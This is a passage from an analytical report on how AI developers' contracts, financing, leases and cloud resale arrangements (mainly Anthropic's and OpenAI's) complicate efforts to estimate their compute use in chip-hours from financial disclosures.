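Outsiders cannot yet use the milestones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic had blacked out parts of the contracts, including the capacity units behind Amazon's funding, prices for groups of chips and several conversion prices. US rules allow a company to omit terms that it treats as private and not material to investors. An investor may not need to know how many chips a milestone represents to value Anthropic, but a verifier needs that number more than the $5 billion figure.

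Besides buying shares, Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion that Anthropic can request until December 2030. According to Zinner, Anthropic must meet conditions in certain compute agreements with other companies and reach targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can postpone the part tied to revenue. Anthropic had drawn none of the money by the end of June 2026, so converting the $20 billion into chip-hours at that point would have counted computation that nobody had bought.

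The facility may be smaller by now, because its limit falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the public offering. Google was one of seven technology companies that agreed to do so, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) gives the companies' combined total but not Google's share. Rijo and Fortune both put Google's conditional funding at $30 billion, so the $20 billion may not cover all of it.

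### Rent paid in notes

The chip company Broadcom went further and agreed to take debt instead of cash for the use of its equipment. Rijo describes a March 2026 contract under which Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, only to cover the quarterly fees for leased chips. The contract rules out any cash loan: "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash."

While Anthropic pays rent with notes, it can run the chips for months without paying the lessor any cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with notes at 9% and left them for three years, it would owe about $1.31 billion. A verifier who watched for payments would find no compute spending in the year the chips ran. If Anthropic then repaid the notes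 in cash, the verifier might overestimate the compute spending by 31% and date it three years too late.

### Amazon's set-off clause

Companies that owe each other money can cancel the debts against each other and pay only the difference. Lawyers call this set-off. Amazon's older notes give Amazon this right, and the exact debts it covers matter.

Zinner reports that Anthropic may have to repay the $6.2 billion of notes in cash when they fall due. Under the reported terms, Amazon can instead choose a "set-off", which deducts the money from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. This would reduce Amazon's payments to Anthropic and leave Anthropic's payments to Amazon for computation unchanged. Mint confirms the size of the notes but does not mention the set-off, and Zinner's article credits a bot as co-author, so the contract would be a more reliable source.

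Amazon owes Anthropic money because it uses Anthropic's models and sells them to others. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google collected customers' payments for about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales in 2025, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic paid them roughly $351 million in fees, about 16 cents per dollar of those sales.

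These sales have since grown enough for a set-off to matter. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $7.8 billion, came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Amazon accounted for half of that, it collected about $3.9 billion in six months. At that rate, Amazon would have to keep everything it collected for more than nine months to recover the full $6.2 billion by set-off, even before fees.

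### How netting hides a quarter of the compute

The effect on a verifier depends on how the companies settle. Take a developer that buys $1,000 million of compute from a provider in one year. The provider owes the developer $400 million for models it has resold, and the developer owes the provider $150 million on a loan that has fallen due. The developer's net cash payment is

> $1,000 million − $400 million + $150 million = $750 million.

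The companies could move the money in three ways:

| How they settle | Developer pays provider | Provider pays developer | Net cash from developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| They pay every debt separately | $1,150 million | $400 million | $750 million |
| They set the loan off against the resale money | $1,000 million | $250 million | $750 million |
| They cancel all three debts against one another | $750 million | Nothing | $750 million |

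An observer who sees only the net payment between the two bank accounts underestimates the compute by a quarter. At $2 per chip-hour, the estimate would be 375 million chip-hours instead of 500 million. If the developer had declared all 500 million, it would seem to have declared more than it bought, and a covert project that used another 100 million might go unnoticed.

An observer who could see each transfer would do better, unless the companies offset all their debts against each other at once. If they paid every debt separately, the observer might still mistake the loan repayment for a compute payment and arrive at $1,150 million. A set-off like the one in Amazon's notes prevents this mistake, because the developer's only payment is then the full compute bill.

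The loan also shows why a plausible total can be misleading. Without the loan, the net payment would be $600 million, and the observer would miss 40% of the compute. A loan repayment of $400 million would bring the net payment to $1,000 million, and the estimate would be right only because two errors had cancelled out.

### What audited accounts repair

A verifier with access to the developer's accounts can avoid most of these errors. Audited accounts normally report gross expense, which is the full cost of what a company bought, regardless of what it received from the same supplier. In the example, the developer would report $1,000 million of compute expense and, separately, the $400 million as revenue. Repaying the loan would not count as an expense. US rules let companies offset some mutual debts on the balance sheet if they have the legal right to settle only the difference and intend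 to do so, but this does not reduce the reported expense. Companies must also disclose significant financing deals that involve no cash, such as the conversion of a loan into shares.

Anthropic's figures seem to follow this pattern. Reuters found that Anthropic reports the platforms' fees as an expense under "sales, marketing, and partnerships" instead of subtracting them from sales. Its $8.95 billion compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 is also separate from a $72.4 billion charge, mainly for the rising value of the notes. A cost for the chips leased from Broadcom should likewise appear once Anthropic can use them, even if it pays in notes. The half-year numbers in an S-1 are usually unaudited, but they follow the same accounting rules.

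Using gross expense therefore avoids the errors caused by netting, counting investments as purchases and revaluing notes. It does not correct for warrants, since the buyer normally subtracts their value from the cost of its chips. It also does not help a verifier who has only bank records. Many developers publish no accounts, and OpenAI has postponed its share listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times.

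The accounts are also only as accurate as the prices in them. The rule on customer payments should catch a deal that inflates the prices of both the shares and the computation, but auditors can apply it only if they know what the shares are worth, which is hard to establish when the shares do not trade. At the end of September 2026, before Anthropic's shares began trading, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, and Anthropic valued the same notes at $15.7 billion less. Cape Fear Advisors say that accounting rules make some difference between a borrower's and a lender's valuations expected, but they found no explanation for one this large.

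## Contract commitments do not show how much was used

Accounts record past spending, but the largest figures published about AI developers are for future spending. By November 2026, Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), while its compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of the year was roughly $18.8 billion. Most of the larger sum is for computation that hasn't happened yet, and some of it may never happen.

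### Five quantities in one contract

One contract can produce five different sums, which headlines often merge:

- The **ceiling** is the most the developer might spend. Announcements usually mark it with "up to".
- The **binding minimum** is what the developer owes regardless of use.
- **Delivered capacity** is the chip time that the provider has made available.
- **Used capacity** is the chip time that the developer took for its workloads.
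- **Cash paid** is what the developer has transferred by a given date.

Suppose a developer and a provider announce a five-year deal worth "up to $15 billion", of which the developer must spend at least $10 billion. The provider makes $12 billion of chip time available at $2 per chip-hour, but the developer uses only $6 billion of it. At the end, the developer owes a $4 billion true-up payment, which covers the difference between its spending and the minimum, and for which it receives no compute.

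| Quantity | Sum | Chip-hours if converted at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $15 billion | 7.5 billion |
| Delivered capacity | $12 billion | 6 billion |
| Binding minimum | $10 billion | 5 billion |
| Cash paid over five years | $10 billion | 5 billion |
| Used capacity | $6 billion | 3 billion |

A verifier who converted either the minimum or the cash into chip-hours would overestimate the developer's use by two-thirds, and might accuse an honest developer of hiding 2 billion chip-hours. Using the minimum can also produce an underestimate. If the developer had used all $12 billion of the delivered capacity, it would have owed no true-up, and an estimate based on the minimum would have missed 1 billion chip-hours.

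Some contracts reserve particular chips for the customer instead of setting a minimum bill. The provider then charges for every chip-hour it delivers, whether or not the customer uses it. In the example, the developer would pay $12 billion for 6 billion chip-hours and use only half of them.

### When the money moves

The effect of a true-up depends on how often the companies compare spending with the minimum. For example, a developer with a minimum of $2 billion a year might use $1 billion of chip time in the first year and $3 billion in the second. If the companies check every year, the developer pays a $1 billion true-up for the first year and $5 billion in total. If they check only the two-year total, it owes no true-up and pays $4 billion. The developer uses 2 billion chip-hours in both cases.

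Prepayment, like buying credits in advance, makes the bank records show too much compute in the first year and too little afterwards.

Delivery schedules cause a similar problem, because providers rarely deliver all the capacity at once. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 billion of chip time spread evenly over five years would give the developer 1 billion chip-hours a year. If the provider instead delivered $0.5 billion in the first year and more in each later year, the developer would get only 250 million chip-hours in the first year. A verifier who used the average would overestimate that year's capacity by a factor of four.

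An average can badly misstate how much Anthropic has committed to pay in a given year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that five of the company's largest deals would cost $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered the capacity. It spread four of them evenly over their terms and took the fifth at its full monthly rate. Spreading all $900.9 billion of Anthropic's commitments evenly to the end of 2045 gives only about $47 billion a year. Observer reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 under Anthropic's own schedule.

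### Anthropic's minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Under a similar contract, it must also spend a minimum amount with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. CNA quotes the true-up clause as Anthropic described it to investors: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The Amazon contract has similar terms, though Zinner notes that both clauses have adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can leave either contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach.

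The Microsoft contract also sets a minimum regardless of use, but Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. This exception could matter because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

While Anthropic prepared its share sale, two of the three minimums kept changing:

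| Minimum | September draft | 26 October filing | 2 November amendment | 10 November amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion | $121.3 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | $44.9 billion | At least $47.2 billion, up to $49.2 billion |

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reported the November 2025 announcement that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft, with up to one gigawatt of Nvidia systems. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* compared the filings of 26 October and 10 November and found that Anthropic's minimum commitments to Microsoft and Google had risen by at least $9.1 billion combined. The 2 November amendment already included Google's share of that increase.

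The Microsoft minimum rose by $13.5 billion between the September draft and the October filing, reflecting a decision about later years. At $2 per chip-hour, the increase equals 6.75 billion chip-hours, but Anthropic had not yet used any of them because the minimum applied only from November.

The minimums also don't show which provider supplies most of the computing. Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training and cloud provider" in April, yet Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that its minimum with Google is larger and covers a shorter period. Sean calculates that, spread evenly, the Google minimum is about $16.5 billion a year and the Amazon minimum $11.0 billion. Amazon could still be the primary provider if Anthropic spends well above the Amazon minimum or if Google's capacity costs more.

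The number of chip-hours a ten-year minimum spend will buy is also uncertain because prices change. At a constant $2 per chip-hour, the Amazon contract would buy 55 billion chip-hours, enough to run about 628,000 chips for ten years. At an average of $1, it would buy twice as many. The contract also covers more than one kind of chip, and Anthropic does not say how it will divide the money among them.

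### Contracts that Anthropic can leave

Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX, grew faster than any of the three minimums. In May 2026, SpaceX disclosed in its registration statement, quoted in Willison (2026), that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its headline. Anthropic's September draft put the deal at up to $84.5 billion, and its October filing put it at up to $120.5 billion, with spending of about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

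Anthropic does not have to spend that much. The agreements' initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as both periods ended, it could leave by the end of June 2027. Even if it paid the full $3.1 billion every month from May 2026 until then, it would spend about $43 billion, little more than a third of the ceiling. The true figure would be lower, because Anthropic did not expect full delivery until December.

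SpaceX can also cancel, so the clause makes both the payment and the capacity uncertain. A verifier who counted three years of SpaceX chips might include chips that SpaceX had taken back for its own models.

Several smaller contracts depend on delivery. Nscale, a company that builds data centres for AI, will supply up to $44.6 billion of Nvidia systems but can bill only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Lambda, another provider of Nvidia chips, has contracts worth about $41.3 billion. It missed a deadline to secure the lease on a facility, so either Lambda or Anthropic can now end $34.9 billion of those contracts, according to TNOnline. Neither had given notice, and Anthropic said it did not currently intend to. The chip supply agreement with AMD has no fixed dollar commitment, so the $20 billion is only an expected amount.

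The least certain sum is an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Google and other providers are due to supply this capacity between 2028 and 2031. Zinner reports that the payments depend on the amount of capacity delivered, its price, how Anthropic deploys it and conditions on that deployment. Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its table of contractual commitments. A verifier who wants to know what the company could run in 2026 should also leave it out.

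Anthropic also buys compute outside these long contracts. When demand exceeded its contracted capacity in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Anthropic told investors that this cost much more than capacity under long contracts, so the $5 billion bought fewer chip-hours than it would have under those contracts. A verifier who looked only at long-term commitments would have missed all of those chip-hours.

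### Why the published totals disagree

In September, Reuters reported from a confidential draft that Anthropic expected to spend "at least $518 billion" with six partners. The amounts in CNA's copy of the report reproduce that total:

> Google 111.1 + Amazon 110.0 + Microsoft 31.4 + Broadcom 161.2 + xAI 84.5 + AMD 20.0 = $518.2 billion.

xAI is the older name of SpaceXAI. The $84.5 billion was the maximum for a deal that Anthropic could largely cancel, so the total was not really a minimum. The first four items add up to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total. This matches Anthropic's statement that, for about 80% of the total, it either could not cancel or would owe the money regardless of use. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives almost the same total.

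*Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, 2026) gives a figure of more than $750 billion from a leaked filing. That figure included agreements Anthropic was still negotiating.

Anthropic left its own total blank in the filing that became public on 26 October, and several outlets added up the contracts themselves. MarketWatch calculated a total of up to $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports the same figure from The New York Times. Tom's Hardware listed nine items and got a total of $782 billion to $807 billion. The $25 billion difference comes entirely from the estimate for later TPU capacity. The other items are a mixture of minimums, ceilings and expected sums.

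Fortune's figure was much lower, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). Fortune added the later TPU capacity to $417 billion of agreements and got $542 billion to $567 billion. UA.News dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with other figures from the filing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives $54.6 billion of minimum purchases and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started at the end of 2025. Even with no overlap, these total only about $104.8 billion.

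| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Total | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Reuters, in CNA | At least $518 billion | Six partners, including a ceiling for xAI |
| October, before the public filing | dpa-AFX | More than $750 billion | Cloud contracts, some still under negotiation |
| Late October | Fortune, in UA.News | $417 billion | Agreements with compute providers, without later TPU capacity |
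| Late October | Fortune, in UA.News | $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus later TPU capacity |
| 26–27 October | MarketWatch, in IBTimes UK, and Muppidi and Hirsch | Up to $807 billion | Contracts in the public filing, at their highest amounts |
| 2 November | Anthropic, in Infobae | $895.4 billion | Commitments and leases to 2045, without later TPU capacity |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in Observer | $900.9 billion | The same categories, updated |

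Anthropic's own totals are the highest even though they exclude the later TPU capacity. Without that capacity, the Tom's Hardware sum falls to $657 billion, about $238 billion less than Anthropic's 2 November figure. Part of the gap may be contracts that Anthropic mentioned in the filing but did not describe. Some commitments also cover buildings and electricity. Global Data Center Hub describes 20-year power and data-centre arrangements in which payments rise annually and Anthropic must pay fuel costs without a cap.

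A verifier cannot work out chip-hours by dividing total contract commitments by a price per chip-hour. Anthropic increasingly leases chips under one contract and houses them in a data centre under another. Dividing both sums by $2 per chip-hour would count the same chips twice, because that price already includes the building and the power.

Even Anthropic's official total of $895.4 billion includes money it may never have to pay. Infobae reports that $213.8 billion of it was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval, which leaves $681.6 billion without them. About half of the total, $447.5 billion, was due by the end of 2030.

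Global Data Center Hub also warns against adding the filing's different measures together. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, and it later added about $245 billion of minimum obligations. These add up to $832 billion, but that total counts some contracts more than once.

### What a provider's backlog reveals

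Providers report the other side of these contracts as remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue that they have not yet earned. Investors often call the total a backlog. It changes over a quarter as follows:

> closing backlog = opening backlog + new contracts − revenue earned from the backlog − cancellations.

If a provider published its backlog for each customer, a verifier could work out how much it had earned from a developer. Suppose a developer's backlog fell from $22 billion to $19 billion in a quarter with no new contracts or cancellations. The provider would have earned $3 billion from that developer, equivalent to 1.5 billion chip-hours at $2 each.

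That revenue may include payment for unused capacity. A true-up reduces the backlog just as use does, because the provider has earned the money either way, but a prepayment leaves the backlog unchanged because the provider still owes the service.

A company's backlog may also include only part of a cancellable contract's headline value. Under US accounting rules, a contract that either side can end without a substantial penalty normally counts only for the period in which both are bound. Once the initial periods of the SpaceXAI agreements have passed, a deal worth up to $120.5 billion might add only about three months of fees to SpaceX's backlog, or $9.3 billion at the full rate. Backlogs also exclude optional purchases above a minimum.

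Most published backlogs combine many customers. Amazon's cloud division had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of it. The calculation requires both companies' filings. Without a figure from the developer, an outsider could not tell whether a larger backlog came from AI training, a bank's databases or a longer contract for the same machines.

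### OpenAI's contracts

Microsoft has disclosed more than most providers about one customer's share of its backlog. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. At the end of 2025, Microsoft reported $625 billion of commercial remaining performance obligations and said about 45% came from OpenAI. That share is about $281 billion, which is consistent with the new contract plus some older commitments.

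The percentage is too coarse to show OpenAI's quarterly use. If Microsoft rounded to the nearest whole number, the true amount could be anywhere from $278 billion to $284 billion. A verifier who subtracted one quarter's figure from another of similar size could be wrong by about $6 billion, which is roughly Microsoft's average quarterly revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their partnership in April 2026, giving OpenAI more freedom to offer its products through other clouds. If OpenAI's $250 billion commitment is a fixed minimum, moving work to other clouds would not reduce what it owes Microsoft. OpenAI might just end up paying Microsoft for some capacity it does not use.

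Oracle's backlog shows that a very large contract exists but not who signed it. The backlog rose from $138 billion at the end of May 2025 to $455 billion three months later. Oracle said three customers had signed the quarter's large deals but did not say how much each had committed. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power over about five years, starting in 2027. If all of it was in the backlog, one customer accounted for about two-thirds of the total, and none of the chips under its contract would start running for more than a year.

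CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, announced that it had signed contracts with OpenAI for up to $11.9 billion in March 2025, $4 billion in May and $6.5 billion in September, a total of $22.4 billion. It reported a revenue backlog of $55.6 billion at the end of September 2025. OpenAI's contracts could account for at most about 40% of that, or somewhat less if CoreWeave had already earned part of the money. Revenue backlog is also broader than remaining performance obligations, because it includes other revenue that CoreWeave expects under committed contracts.

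OpenAI's original contract with Amazon and the later addition total $138 billion. If Amazon's $578 billion backlog included all of that and the full Anthropic minimum, the two developers would account for about 43% of it. That share is probably too high, because providers remove revenue from their backlog as they earn it, and the backlog may not include optional parts of either deal.

The contract figures for OpenAI's four suppliers add up to about $710 billion. Like the Anthropic totals, this combines different kinds of figures, including a reported total for Oracle and maximum amounts for CoreWeave.

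### A bound on future capacity

Commitments become useful once the verifier knows when each provider will deliver the chips and what it will charge. For contracts that charge for capacity as the provider delivers it,

> chip-hours delivered in a year ≤ charges for that year's chip time ÷ lowest plausible price per chip-hour.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. If all of it paid for chip time at $2 an hour, it would buy about 35 billion chip-hours, or 4.0 million chips running around the clock. At $1.70 an hour, the rough estimate of a provider's costs from *Who Pays for Thinking?*, it would buy about 42 billion chip-hours, or 4.7 million chips. The real number should be lower because some of the money pays for other things and some may be true-ups.

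Electric power offers a separate check on the estimate of 4.0 million chips. *Future in motion* (Muppidi and Huang) reports that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and about 1.3 kilowatts is a reasonable assumption once its share of the server and cooling is included. At that rate, 3.5 gigawatts would run 2.7 million chips and 7 gigawatts would run 5.4 million, and the estimate falls between the two. Anthropic uses several kinds of chip with different prices and power needs, so this check supports little more than the estimate's order of magnitude.

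The same check works for OpenAI's Oracle contract. At $2 per chip-hour, a steady $60 billion a year would pay for about 3.4 million chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that the contract would require 4.5 gigawatts, which works out to 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If the result had been 10 kilowatts per chip, the verifier would have reason to suspect that the price, the delivery schedule or the power figure was wrong.

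An estimate of compute based on long-term contracts leaves out short-term purchases and any chips the developer owns. Anthropic's short-term purchases were $5 billion in one quarter, which would be $20 billion a year at that rate. The verifier has to add these sources before treating the total as an upper limit. If the declared workloads then need more chip-hours than the limit allows, the developer has probably left out a supplier or the assumed price is too high. If they need fewer, the gap could come from undeclared work, late delivery or idle chips.

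## Resale and leasing obscure whose computation it is

A verifier who has correctly converted the money into chip-hours still has to determine which company used them. A lender, a landlord, a guarantor and one or two cloud providers may all be involved in supplying the chips to the company that runs the workload, and several of them may report the same chips in their accounts. The company that runs the workload may not publish accounts.

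### A $35 billion lease, link by link

At least ten companies were involved in a June 2026 deal to finance Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps to design, for Anthropic to use. Apollo (2026), an investment firm that led the deal with its rival Blackstone, announced $35 billion for more than one gigawatt of computing. The chips were to go into sites run by Fluidstack, a cloud start-up, from the middle of the year.

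The chips and the buildings have different owners. According to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, a special-purpose vehicle (a company that exists only for this deal) buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle borrows $30 billion through two classes of senior notes and $4.5 billion through junior notes. Atlas SP, part of Apollo, put in $0.8 billion as equity and in effect owns the vehicle.

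If Anthropic stops paying rent for long enough, the vehicle sells the chips, and Broadcom pays holders of the senior notes whatever the sale does not cover. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* instead reports that Broadcom supports only the interest payments. It also reports that the lenders provide the money in stages, so the amount the vehicle has drawn by a given date may be a better guide to how many chips it has bought than the $35 billion headline figure.

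A separate deal covers the buildings. Bloomberg's *Google helps secure $35 billion funding for Anthropic data centres* lists five sites in the United States. TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner, is developing two of them, and Cipher Digital and Hut 8 are developing one each. A joint venture between Fluidstack and Next Frontier is developing the fifth. The developers raised over $15 billion in bonds for construction. Fluidstack leases all five sites and has its own agreement with Anthropic.

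The parties' accounts would look roughly like this, though the details depend on contracts that are mostly private:

| Party | What it does | What it would record |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Supplies the chips and supports the senior notes | Chip revenue and a possible liability |
| Google | Develops the chips and guarantees Fluidstack's rent | Any TPU revenue and a small sum for the guarantee |
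| Special-purpose vehicle | Owns the chips | Chips or rent receivable, and $34.5 billion of debt once fully drawn |
| Apollo, Blackstone and other lenders | Lend to the vehicle | Notes and interest |
| Data-centre developers | Build the sites | Buildings, bonds and rent from Fluidstack |
| Fluidstack | Leases and operates the sites | Rent paid to the developers and income from Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Runs the workloads | Chip leases and payments for the sites |

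Only Anthropic's row concerns the use of the chips, and for months nobody outside could read it. Anthropic published no accounts before its registration statement in October, and Fluidstack and the vehicle are private. A reader of the other companies' published accounts could have found chip sales, loans, buildings and a tenant called Fluidstack, but not the chip-hours Anthropic used. Hut 8 did mention Anthropic in a December 2025 announcement, and Apollo named it as the customer in its press release.

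Anthropic's own disclosure doesn't list this deal separately either. CNA reports that the September draft includes about $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related equipment leases, far more than this one financing. The arrangement is also starting to be repeated. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal from October 2026, in which another new company buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion.

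By June 2026, Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease data centres itself, according to CNA's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google*. Anthropic would be both the tenant and the user of the chips at those sites, so it would be easier to trace whose computation ran there.

### What Google's backstop adds

A backstop is a third party's promise to pay if a tenant or borrower does not. Under Google's backstop, which covers the buildings, Google repays the bondholders if Fluidstack defaults or goes bankrupt. Bloomberg notes that this applies only once a data centre is running and Fluidstack's lease has begun. Because the bondholders can rely on Google's credit instead of a start-up's, the developers can borrow more cheaply. Google gets more places to put its chips. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's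 rent*, describes the guarantees as Google's way of selling TPUs.

Sina Finance's *Google cleverly uses Wall Street financing methods to expand chip sales* (2026) reports that the most Google might have to pay under these promises rose from $6.5 billion in September 2025 to $43.8 billion at the end of June 2026. Google's balance sheet included $815 million for them, its estimate of their probable cost. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that the maximum had reached $48.0 billion by the end of September, and that Google had promised another $27.7 billion.

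Neither the maximum nor the $815 million measures compute. The June guarantees covered about ten projects with a combined 2.4 gigawatts, and none of the projects had opened by late July. They had therefore supplied no chip-hours, but a verifier who divided $43.8 billion by $2 per chip-hour would have estimated 21.9 billion.

That figure would be wrong even for finished sites, because the guarantees cover building rent, a small part of the cost of a chip-hour. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the H100 figure used earlier, 2.4 gigawatts would run about 1.8 million chips. Those chips could supply 21.9 billion chip-hours in about 16 months, while many of the leases last up to 15 years. Adding the developers' $15 billion of bonds to the guarantees would count the same money twice, because the rent that Google guarantees repays the bonds.

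Capacity figures overlap in the same way. Google backstops all five sites in the TPU financing, so the gigawatt Apollo announced is presumably part of Google's 2.4 gigawatts. It may also be part of the capacity Anthropic reports to its investors.

The backstop makes Google a promising source on the final customer. Google looks past Fluidstack to that customer when it assesses the risk of a guarantee, so it probably knows more about the user than a bond document contains. But a default could change the user, because Google could take over the lease for itself or its cloud customers, or sublet the building. Wallstreetcn's *Google's Off-Balance Sheet Guarantees Surge Sixfold in Nine Months to $43.8 Billion* (2026) explains that a separate arrangement finances the chips, often with Broadcom's own guarantee. Google would therefore not automatically get the chips, and the building and the chips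 could end up with different companies.

### Chips that pass through another cloud

A large cloud provider can rent chips from a smaller one and use them itself or rent them to its own customers. Either way, the smaller provider's accounts record the large cloud provider as the customer.

CNBC reported in 2023, citing an unnamed source, that Microsoft had signed with CoreWeave so that OpenAI would have enough computing power. Before going public in 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Microsoft accounted for 62% of its $1.9 billion revenue in 2024, or about $1.2 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, that would have bought 600 million chip-hours, equivalent to around 68,000 chips running all year.

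The CNBC report is evidence of what this capacity was for, but it doesn't show how much of it reached OpenAI. Microsoft could have given OpenAI all 68,000 chips, or used them for its own products and given OpenAI other chips from its own data centres. CoreWeave's revenue figures are consistent with both cases. Since OpenAI began buying directly from CoreWeave in 2025, its chip-hours could also be split between two CoreWeave customers, Microsoft and OpenAI itself.

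Google has also acted as an intermediary. The Information reported that OpenAI would rent chips from Google's cloud, even though the two companies compete. Reuters then reported in June 2025, again citing unnamed sources, that CoreWeave would supply Google with some of this capacity and Google would provide some itself. Reuters gave no quantities. A verifier who added up CoreWeave's sales, Google's sales and OpenAI's purchases could count the same chips three times.

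A later contract is much larger. SpaceX said in June 2026 that Google would pay it $920 million a month for computing capacity from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bloomberg. The payments would total about $30.4 billion over 33 months. At $2 per chip-hour, each month's payment would buy 460 million chip-hours, enough to run about 630,000 chips around the clock.

The announcement identifies who pays for these chips, but not whose workloads will run on them. Google might train its own Gemini models on them, rent them to cloud customers, or do both and change the mix every month. Anthropic is a plausible user because it is a large customer of Google's cloud and also rents from SpaceX directly, but neither fact shows that it will use these chips. A careful estimate would leave the 460 million chip-hours unassigned until Google, or somebody with access to its records, says who used them.

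### Models that a cloud sells to its own customers

Resale can also run in the other direction, with a cloud provider selling access to a developer's model. The developer's accounts may then leave out the cost of running the chips that answer customers' requests (inference).

According to Mint, 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hindustan Times explains that customers can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts.

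The accounting suggests that Anthropic bears the cost of that inference. According to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, Anthropic reports the whole sale as its own revenue because it is the "principal", the party that sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service. A principal normally records the cost of delivery too. Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic's cost of revenue, $2.38 billion for the half-year, as the cost of running Claude for paying customers, and mentions no exception for those who buy through a cloud. If Anthropic does bear the cost, the inference is already part of its $8.95 billion compute and infrastructure expense, and a verifier who added the clouds' Claude sales to that figure would count the same work twice.

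This is inferred from Anthropic's accounting, though, and the fees give some reason to doubt it. In 2025, Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents per dollar of these sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to channel partners, which include the cloud providers, were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. Sales through the three clouds were about $7.8 billion, so the increase alone equals about 35 cents per dollar of those sales.

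At the old rate of 16 cents, the three clouds would have kept about $1.25 billion, which leaves roughly $1.5 billion to explain. The explanation may be innocent, since Anthropic added Microsoft to the group and may also pay partners outside the three clouds or have agreed to higher commissions. The fee could also include some payment for chips that the clouds operate, which a verifier would be unlikely to look for among sales and marketing fees. If all of the $1.5 billion paid for chips at $2 per chip-hour, it would buy 750 million chip-hours, adding about a sixth to what the reported compute expense would buy at the same price.

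OpenAI's models on Azure probably follow the opposite pattern. Microsoft states in its Azure OpenAI documentation that it hosts the models in its own environment and that the service does not connect to services OpenAI operates, such as ChatGPT. Microsoft therefore supplies the chips and presumably records their cost. OpenAI might record a share of the revenue, but a payment for using a model can't be converted into chip-hours.

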